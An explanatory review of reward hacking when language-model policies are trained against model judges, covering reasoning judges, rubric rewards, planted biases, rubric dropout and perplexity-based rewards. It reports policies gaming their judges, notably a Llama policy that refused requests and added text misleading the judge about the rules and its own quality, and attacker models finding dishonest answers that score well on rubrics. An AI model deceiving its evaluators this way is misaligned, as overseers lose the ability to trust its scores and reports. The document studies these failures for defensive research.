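Every judge that scored without reasoning failed as a training target. Most of the policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained against, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but gold scores still fell for the policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Penalising drift from the starting policy did not prevent the fall at any of the four strengths the team tried, and neither did giving the judge written criteria for each request.

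With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then steeply. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak to keep policies from eventually getting worse, though they declined less than with the non-reasoning judge of that size.

The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed texts alongside the outcome of training. An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce.

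| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early peak |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4 billion, imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 4 billion, reasoned but never saw that reasoning | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8 billion, imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
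| 8 billion, reasoned but never saw that reasoning | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |

Agreement with the gold standard on fixed texts was a poor guide to which judge to train with. The large judge without reasoning agreed more often than the small judge that had imitated the gold standard, but policies trained against the small judge received higher gold scores.

The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at three levels of effort:

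| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

The low-effort judge led to the most severe reward hacking of the three. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, but on average they were weaker than those trained with the high-effort judge.

### How the policies got their high scores

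These scores would justify paying for a judge that reasons at length, but the researchers also read what the best-scoring policies had written. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge typically refused the request and added text that misled the judge about what the rules allowed and how good the response was. This pattern was consistent across the 100 outputs they inspected.

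The judges' prompt already included instructions to look for text crafted to obtain a high score and to mark it very low. Liu and colleagues reworded the prompt several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had left deliberate manipulation of the reward out of their analysis because they thought their models were too weak for it, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment a policy with 8 billion parameters learned to deceive a judge about 15 times its size.

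The outputs also deceived a judge that had played no part in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. On its 250 creative-writing requests, the policy's score against Gemini 2.0 Flash was 89.6 per cent:

| Model | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% |
| Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% |
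| Llama policy trained with a single-score reasoning judge | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 72.5% |

These scores include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the pairwise version scored 99.2 per cent. Two policies that had learned to mislead judges therefore ranked above most of the leading models of early 2025. On the benchmark's other set, of difficult practical questions, the single-score version scored only 39.1 per cent, but the pairwise version scored 86.2. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, which the researchers attributed to differences between the starting models.

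Anyone who read a few of these outputs would notice the problem at once. It would be much harder to notice that a policy had learned to write stories slightly more ornate than readers like, because its outputs would still look like stories.

### What the reasoning judge cost

Each policy run used 32 Nvidia A100 processors for the policy and another 32 for the reasoning judge. The full 1,200 updates took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 processor-hours. Based on the published timings, training the judge beforehand took between 800 and 1,500 processor-hours over two stages, excluding the time gpt-oss-120b took to produce scores.

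With the pairwise judge, each rollout's reward was its win rate within its group, and training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware. At that rate, 1,200 updates would take about a month, and the team did not attempt larger pairwise experiments.

### A second judge with the same blind spots

A second judge is a useful check on a trained policy only if it makes different mistakes from the first, but on Arena-Hard, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 made the same ones. Both models come from OpenAI, so this result alone doesn't show that another company's model would have misjudged the same outputs.

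Other evidence suggests that changing companies is not enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err on the same pairs of responses. They convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into the number of independent judges that n judges are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five open models, each prompted in two ways, gave ten judgements per pair. These judgements had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than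 one such item would be expected.

The correlation of 0.56 between the judges' errors makes a second judge much less useful. Suppose that two judges are each wrong on 8 per cent of pairs. If their errors were independent, the second judge would repeat the first one's mistake 8 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, it does so about 60 per cent of the time. This higher rate matters because training pushes the policy towards texts that the first judge gets wrong. However, the figure comes from ordinary texts, and none of these studies measured it on the outputs of a policy trained against one of the judges.

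A judge may be especially lenient towards a policy that resembles it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family.

Panels of judges have the same problem. When Yue and Vance replaced their single judge with a majority vote of five, the two policies they trained still refused 85 and 95 per cent of the questions about former-state capitals that they could answer, because the judges shared the same uncertainty. Mixing strong and weak judges seems to help more. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the panel's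 effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. But a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was right 93.3 per cent of the time, so the more independent panel was not the most accurate.

### When the gold standard is also a model

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective, as measured by the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, and that access to its reasoning is essential to this. They suggest that detailed supervision of the reasoning process may help. But their data would also fit if the smaller judges had acquired gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. Outputs that wrongly earned high scores from those judges would then earn them from gpt-oss-120b too. Judges that never saw the reasoning would have different weaknesses, and a policy that exploited those would score lower with gpt-oss-120b.

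If that is right, policies hacked the reward under both kinds of judge, and the gold standard could detect it under only one. The experiment can't settle this because every score comes from a model. It can show that a policy moved away from gpt-oss-120b's preferences, but not whether people would have liked the responses better or worse. For instance, the slow improvement before the steep rise may have been real, and human ratings of outputs saved at different stages would have shown when it ended.

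The study also trained on general requests, so it provides little evidence about how a policy trained only on fiction would behave. Gao and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their experiment had a similar limitation, because it left out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. The mathematics experiments avoid the problem because they have an answer key.

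## Rubrics as rewards

The Llama policy that learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b was rewarded with a single score for the whole response. A rubric replaces that score with a list of weighted criteria, which a judge assesses one by one, so the developer can see which criteria earned the reward.

### From criteria to a number

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which grade each quality on a scale, from atomic ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. For atomic rubrics, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

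(weights of the criteria met + weights of the faults avoided) / (sum of all the weights)

A rubric for the garage story might have three criteria and one fault:

| Item | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending follows from an earlier clue | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Each sister has her own voice | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| The story is about 600 words long | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Fault: the narrator explains the theme | 4 | Absent | 4 |

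The story earns 11 of 14 points, so its reward is 0.79. If the judge wrongly decides that each sister has her own voice, the reward rises to 1.

A mistake like this can reverse a ranking. A second story that gets the voices right but runs to 900 words earns 12 points, or 0.86. It should beat the first story, but it loses because of the judge's mistake.

Because the formula gives credit for avoiding faults, a blank page would score 4/14, or 0.29. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, subtracts points for faults and divides by the sum of the positive weights. On that scale, the first story would score 7/10 and the blank page 0. For any one prompt, though, the two scales rank the rollouts identically and give the same advantages.

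### Rubrics written from reference answers

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that a verifier is a special case of this formula, a rubric with a single criterion such as "the answer is 14". To extend the method to questions without such a check, they had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Given a reference answer, the model wrote 7 to 20 items and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. It phrased pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so a response earned points by avoiding them. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini to judge 16 rollouts per question.

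The team tried two ways of combining the items. In one, the judge scored each item and a program added up the weights. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, but it gives up the separate verdicts that make a rubric easy to inspect.

Compared with a judge that gave one mark without a rubric, this version achieved relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond result is arguably the better evidence, though the gain is smaller, because the questions have known answers. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than question-specific rubrics.

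Another experiment trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric versions in the table used the single mark.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| One mark, no rubric and no reference answer | 23.9% |
| One mark, reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
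| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each added about 8 points, while a rubric written from a reference answer added 12. The rubric without a reference answer is the closest to the situation in fiction. However, HealthBench itself grades responses with rubrics, so it favors policies that have learned to satisfy rubrics.

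### When the judge misapplies the rubric

A policy's rubric reward can rise without its responses getting better, either because the judge gives credit for criteria the responses don't meet or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud et al. measured these two problems separately.

To isolate the judge's mistakes, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, and the strong judge was gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses against the same rubrics but was not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92 per cent of both.

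Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, and counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it. The rate of wrong credits is weighted by criterion, so if the judge newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30 per cent.

| | Weak judge: wrong new credits | Strong judge: wrong new credits |
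|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The starting rates of wrong new credits may be high partly because a careless judge's verdicts vary by chance from one response to the next, so the rise in those rates is better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit the judge. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their rate of wrong new credits also rose by about 25 points.

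HealthBench scores showed a similar split. Both medical policies started at 0.214. The one trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates, then lost about a fifth of its gain by update 450. The other reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

The panel's verdicts are still model judgments. Measured against pass-or-fail labels from medical and scientific experts, its members had F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100. The strong judge matched the panel with 80 in both fields, and the weak judge scored 76 and 75. The two training judges were therefore only about four to six points apart on fixed texts, far closer than their results in training.

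The team also collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had language models describe and sort the reasons. Applied to the garage story, the three types would look like this:

- The judge accepts part of a compound criterion (36.0 per cent of cases). The rubric asks that the sisters quarrel and make up, and the judge gives credit for the quarrel.
- The judge treats something unstated as if it were stated (34.6 per cent). The rubric asks the story to say who owned the unknown car, and the judge infers the owner from a hint.
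- The judge matches too loosely (29.4 per cent). The rubric asks that the receipt change the sisters' opinion of their father, and the judge gives credit because the story mentions a receipt.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. In medicine, a patient may well miss advice that a response only implies. But fiction often works by implication, so a judge that infers who owned the car may be interpreting the story correctly. A strict rubric could train the policy to write stories that spell everything out.

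### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Consulting three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive. As a cheaper check, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric in its prompt and writes ten responses to each of 300 questions. The program then computes how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in view:

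gap = average over tokens of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as it does with it.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 updates of it. The weak judge's own reward was highest at or near the end of training, so it did not indicate when the panel's score had peaked. A developer who stopped training when the gap peaked would have kept nearly the best version of the policy.

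On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model's prompt included the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the policy's score without the rubric above 0.38. Many of the criteria state facts that the answer should contain, so the rubric supplies much of the answer, but the gap still shows how little of the rubric the policy learned.

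The gap measures progress towards the responses that the rubric encourages, whether or not they are good, so it can't be used to detect a bad rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap was still closing at the last checkpoint, even though other judgments suggested that the policy's responses had become worse by then.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Those judgments came from the same three panel models, this time without the rubrics. They compared responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with responses from the model before training. With the rubric in view, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. These are the average marks without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7:

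| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The problem lies in what the rubrics reward, so a better judge would not have prevented this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to things a response should contain, such as particular facts, disclaimers or formatting, and only 9 per cent to errors or other things it should avoid. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer but hard to list every way an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of "contain" criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 28 to 43 per cent, while the share of "avoid" criteria fell from 52 to 50 per cent. Longer responses also made more false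 claims. The researchers note that these are correlations and they did not test a rubric with different weights.

The panel's preference for the untrained model can be discounted somewhat, because the prompt for the judges without a rubric was hardly neutral and no people compared the responses. Those judges were told to mark conciseness and relevance among other qualities, to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Still, conciseness fell by almost three points, which is too much to dismiss, and all three judges gave the trained model lower marks for factual correctness.

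Overall quality, as scored by GPT-5.4, fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, the falls were 0.31 and 1.65.

HealthBench scores can hide this kind of decline. On HealthBench questions, the medical policy trained with the strong judge improved from 0.21 to 0.31 under the physicians' rubrics, but its overall mark without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. That fall is smaller than on the training rubrics, perhaps because 22.5 per cent of HealthBench's weight goes to things a response should avoid. The HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* could hide a similar decline.

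For the garage story, a rubric that rewards a planted clue, distinct voices and sensory detail would give full marks to a story with all three, even one with five metaphors for grief. A developer could add "no more than two metaphors" to the rubric, but the policy might then overuse similes.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

Judges have several biases at once, and researchers can't observe true quality, so it is hard to tell which bias a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the judge's score as

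score = true quality + bias + noise

and then plant a bias of their own. One judge scored each response against the rubric. A second looked for a chosen feature, and the program added 0.5 to the reward whenever it found one. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health tasks, with one planted bias in each of eight runs. In six of them, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the total reward kept rising while the first judge's score levelled off or fell.

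Exploitation began after 68 to 478 updates. On the instruction-following task, the policy began to exploit the bonus for particular words after 116 updates but the bonus for self-praise only after 478. The delay seems to depend on whether the rewarded feature tends to appear in good responses. During the first 60 updates, responses with the favoured words had slightly better odds of success (an odds ratio of 1.09), whereas responses containing self-praise had much worse odds (0.53). When a feature often appears in good responses, training on them probably spreads it before the bonus has much effect. The pattern held fairly well across the six runs, but that is a small sample.

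The feature then spread faster when the policy could produce it more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95 per cent of the time but the fixed format only 66 per cent, and the format spread more slowly in training. If the same holds in fiction, a policy trained with a judge that favours ornate prose should start exploiting that preference early, since ornate prose is easy to write and many good stories contain some.

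On HealthBench, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a planted bias and 42.8 for the model before training. But the 0.5 bonus was very large, equal to the score above which the researchers counted a response as successful, and natural biases are presumably weaker. The first judge's score is also an imperfect measure of quality, since that judge has its own biases.

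### Adding criteria one at a time

A policy has less time to exploit a rubric if the rubric keeps changing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 updates. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With four criteria, the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

The judge is a frozen copy of the model before training. For each criterion it compares the rollouts in pairs, and each rollout's score is its win rate. Suppose that a garage story beats six of its seven rivals on the newest criterion and three of the seven on each of the older ones. Its reward is then

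1/2 × 6/7 + 1/2 × 3/7 = 0.64

The interval of 100 updates comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained policies on one criterion alone, such as character development. Performance on that criterion improved steadily for 200 updates, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 and then declined. This is another example of the omission problem, because a rubric with one criterion leaves out nearly everything else that makes a story good.

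The method needs many comparisons. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, so a rubric of 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt by the end of training. Marking each rollout once against the whole rubric would take 8 evaluations.

### Is judging easier than writing?

A model can learn from its own verdicts only if it judges better than it writes. The generation-verification gap expresses this as a number. It is the average quality of the response that a model picks from N of its own attempts, minus the average quality of a single attempt. For two attempts, Motwani and colleagues show that the gap has two factors:

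gap = average difference in quality × (probability of picking the better one − ½)

where the probability gives more weight to pairs that differ more. If two garage stories differ by 0.2 on average and the model picks the better one 70 per cent of the time, choosing between them gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The gap disappears if the policy's stories all become equally good or if the judge can no longer tell them apart, and it becomes negative if the judge starts to prefer the worse ones. The researchers also prove that a small enough training step on win rates improves quality in proportion to the gap. But this is the gap at that moment, so a positive one at the start doesn't guarantee that training will keep helping.

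In a test for a gap in fiction, Qwen3 models wrote N stories for each prompt, compared them in pairs and picked the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with five others that had been set aside. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when N was only 2, and their advantage grew with N and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. This shows that the small models' choices tend to agree with GPT-5.2's. If all the models favor ornate prose, picking the most ornate story would also produce a positive gap.

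The human evaluation of the trained policy doesn't depend on GPT-5.2. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from Qwen3-4B before and after training, and preferred the trained version 70.5 per cent of the time. All three agreed on 70.8 per cent of the pairs. If each had independently picked the trained version at random 70.5 per cent of the time, all three would have agreed on only about 38 per cent, so they were evidently responding to real differences between the stories. By the standards of the field, this is strong evidence that a model can improve its fiction with its own judgments.

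The comparison between the method and ordinary rubric training comes only from model judges, most often GPT-5.2, not from the annotators. The table gives win rates against the untrained model. FictionBench and Creative Writing v3 are two sets of writing prompts.

| Comparison | Fixed rubric, one score per story | Rubric Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|
| FictionBench, GPT-5.2 | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Creative Writing v3, GPT-5.2 | 61.1% | 69.3% |
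| Creative Writing v3, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| Creative Writing v3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9% | 65.4% |
| Professional annotators | Not tested | 70.5% |

All three model judges ranked the new method ahead, so the result doesn't depend entirely on GPT-5.2. But when Claude scored the stories against a rubric instead of comparing them, the trained policy scored slightly lower than the untrained model (40.0 vs. 40.8).

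The researchers also used GPT-5.2 as the judge when they tested the method's two parts separately on fiction. The last column shows the improvement on HealthBench, where they used 13 general criteria and added one every 50 updates.

| Version | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, single scores | 57.5% | 61.1% | +8.3% |
| Criteria added gradually, single scores | 55.7% | 61.4% | +13.4% |
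| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% | Not reported |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 69.3% | +14.6% |

In fiction, most of the improvement came from comparing stories in pairs. Adding the criteria gradually made little difference, and that difference may be noise, because three random orders of the same criteria produced win rates from 51 to 72 per cent on Creative Writing v3. But on HealthBench, adding the criteria gradually accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably score a criterion such as "lists all side effects" without a comparison, but needs two stories to compare for "has a clear plot structure" to mean much.

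The 13 general criteria also improved the HealthBench score slightly more than rubrics written for each conversation, which improved it by 13.5 per cent. Gunjal's team had found that generic criteria did worse. The schedule may explain why the findings differ, since the general criteria improved the score by only 8.3 per cent when training used all of them from the start.

### Hiding criteria at random

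*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric unchanged but leaves a random subset of its criteria out of the reward at each update. The judge still marks every criterion, and the program computes the reward from those that remain, so the method needs no extra computation.

The same criteria must be hidden for every rollout of a prompt. Otherwise, two identical stories could get different rewards by chance. The first garage story above fails only on the sisters' voices, so it would earn 6/9, or 0.67, if the criterion about the ending were hidden, and 1 if the criterion about voices were hidden.

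The method aims to make shortcuts less dependable. A policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary may satisfy "well organised" on every prompt, but with dropout it earns the reward only when the program happens to keep that criterion. On average, dropout changes a rollout's advantage only by a constant factor, which GRPO removes. What it adds is noise, and more of it for rollouts whose lead depends on a single criterion. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the variance is

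f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²dₖ²

where f is the fraction hidden, wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and dₖ is the rollout's verdict on it (1 or 0) minus the group's average. Compare a lead of 6 points that comes from one criterion with a lead of 6 points that comes from six criteria worth 1 point each, taking each d as 1 for simplicity. With half of the criteria hidden, the standard deviation is 3 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. Noisier rewards slow learning, so the policy should be slower to learn tricks that satisfy only one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

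They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark responses to new questions. In the ordinary medical run with the largest model, Claude's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around update 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest model, with late scores averaged over updates 400 to 600.

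| Criteria hidden | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, even the run with half of the criteria hidden lost 16 points after its peak, so stopping ordinary training at the right moment would have produced a much better policy than training with dropout for hundreds more updates. Dropout is more useful when a developer can't tell when to stop, as is usual in creative writing.

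Hiding between 30 and 50 per cent of the criteria worked best in most settings. At 60 per cent, the medical score late in training was half a point lower than with ordinary training, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task. For the smallest model, hiding half gave no benefit in medicine. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

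Many rubrics contain near-duplicates, such as "clearly written" and "easy to follow". If the program hides each with probability 0.5 independently, it hides both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards the same behaviour. A version called Block Dropout hides similar criteria together. It improved Claude's scores further in both subjects and at every model size. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differ most, did worse than ordinary training, with a late medical score of 27.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

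They did not test fiction. Motwani's team included a form of dropout in their comparisons. It raised the fixed rubric's win rate on FictionBench from 57.5 to 65.7 per cent but lowered it on Creative Writing v3 from 61.1 to 55.4 per cent.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Dropout and the gradual schedule both take the rubric's contents as given, but developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training a policy on it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. On 8 to 26 per cent of 150 tasks, an attacking model found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as an honest one. One rubric gave full marks for claiming a 0.0 per cent probability that ivermectin prevents Covid-19, although the evidence supported no figure. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the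 measured rate ranged from 33 to 76 per cent depending on which model checked for dishonesty.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use such attacks to repair the rubric. One model writes a flawed response that earns full marks, a judge confirms the flaw, and another model revises the rubric to penalise it, for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best rival method, and training with them produced the best policy in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method depends on a judge that can recognise flaws the rubric misses. This is feasible for factual errors, such as placing Paris in Asia in one of the paper's examples, but much harder for flaws such as dullness in a story.

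## Rewards computed from existing texts

A repaired rubric still needs a judge to apply it to the policy's stories. A developer can avoid needing a judge by starting from a story that people already like. The policy writes a plan or a chain of reasoning, which a program adds to a language model's prompt to measure the probability the model assigns to the existing story. The more the added text raises that probability, the higher the policy's reward.

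### Perplexity

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model is prompted with only the request for a garage story, and assigns four tokens of an existing version the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely tokens. When a plan is added to the prompt, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Their product is 1/32, so the perplexity falls by 41 per cent, to about 2.4.

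Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal, which is also the basis of Materzok's curiosity index. Materzok measured how surprising the policy's own plots were, whereas here the text is fixed and only the plans vary. A highly original story may have a high perplexity under every plan, but this isn't a problem because only the differences between plans matter. The measure also takes little compute, since the model processes the story once and generates no text.

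### Reverse-Engineered Reasoning

People publish stories, but they seldom publish the thinking that led to them. Reverse-Engineered Reasoning, a method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, works backwards from a finished text to a chain of reasoning that could have produced it:

1. Take a request and a good text that answers it.
2. Show both to a language model and have it draft the reasoning behind the text.
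3. Pick one segment of the reasoning and have the model write several more detailed versions of it.
4. Insert each version into the reasoning in turn and compute the perplexity of the text.
5. Keep the version with the lowest perplexity, or the original segment if no version beats it.
6. Repeat from line 3 with another segment, until the perplexity reaches a target or the rounds run out.
7. Fine-tune a policy on the request, the finished reasoning and the text.

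The first draft of the plan for the garage story might say that the sisters find something that changes their view of their father. A later version might specify that they find a receipt for an unknown car and that the reader learns the owner's name only in the last scene. Unlike a tree search, the method always has a complete plan to edit, so it can score every change without first completing a story.

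The search favours whatever lowers perplexity, even if the reasoning is no better, just as a search with a judge favours whatever the judge overrates. But it uses perplexity only to select which reasoning enters the training data. The policy then learns by imitating that reasoning, without thousands of updates that push it towards the measure's mistakes.

The texts came from WritingPrompts, with upvotes as a rough sign of quality; from classic books, for which GPT-4o invented suitable requests; and from public collections of prompts and answers. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 20,000 chains of reasoning for 16,000 requests, under instructions that encouraged hesitant phrases such as "Hmm, maybe" and "Wait, that's a bit". Wang and colleagues added public examples of reasoning about mathematics, code and science, bringing the total to 37,000 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on them to produce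 DeepWriter-8B.

They tested it on LongBench-Write, which asks for very long texts, HelloBench, which uses requests from real users, and WritingBench:

| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, narrative tasks | WritingBench, literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 76.5 | 82.6 | 52.1 |
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 87.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 87.6 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 59.4 |
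| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 79.4 |

Language models gave all of these scores. Claude 3.7 judged LongBench-Write and WritingBench, including Claude's own outputs, and GPT-4o judged HelloBench. DeepWriter's lead over LongWriter-8B is also hard to interpret, because LongWriter started from an older Llama model. DeepWriter trailed GPT-4o by 1.7 to 7.3 points across WritingBench's six fields, with the widest gap in literature and arts.

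The comparison with reduced versions of the method is more informative:

| Version | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, narrative tasks | WritingBench, literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.3 | 87.5 | 70.6 |
| First drafts of the reasoning, no search | 83.2 | 84.5 | 65.7 |
| No phrases of hesitation | 87.0 | 82.8 | 62.0 |
| No literature, arts or everyday-life examples | 88.8 | 85.3 | 69.8 |
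| None of the 20,000 examples | 82.9 | 73.7 | 57.7 |

The second row isolates the contribution of the perplexity-guided search, which added about five points in literature and arts, less than the phrases of hesitation did. The last row shows a much larger drop, but that version lacked both the good texts and the reasoning. A policy trained on the same texts without reasoning would have separated the two effects, but Wang and colleagues report no such version.

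The measure can also be gamed, because the model that writes the reasoning can see the text and lower the perplexity by copying from it. For example, an 800-token story with an average surprisal of 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8. If the reasoning quotes one 20-token sentence from the story, the surprisal of that sentence drops to almost zero. The perplexity of the whole story then falls by 5 per cent, to 7.6, which might be a larger drop than real insight into the plot would produce.

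The instructions forbid copying but also ask for a draft that resembles an early version of the text, which makes copying hard to distinguish from drafting. The two filters that Wang and colleagues describe remove repetitive reasoning and reasoning that never reaches a conclusion, but not copied phrases. DeepWriter has no finished text to draw on when it later plans a new story, so training on leaked details could teach it to state a detail without working out why the story needs it.

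### Predicting the next chapter

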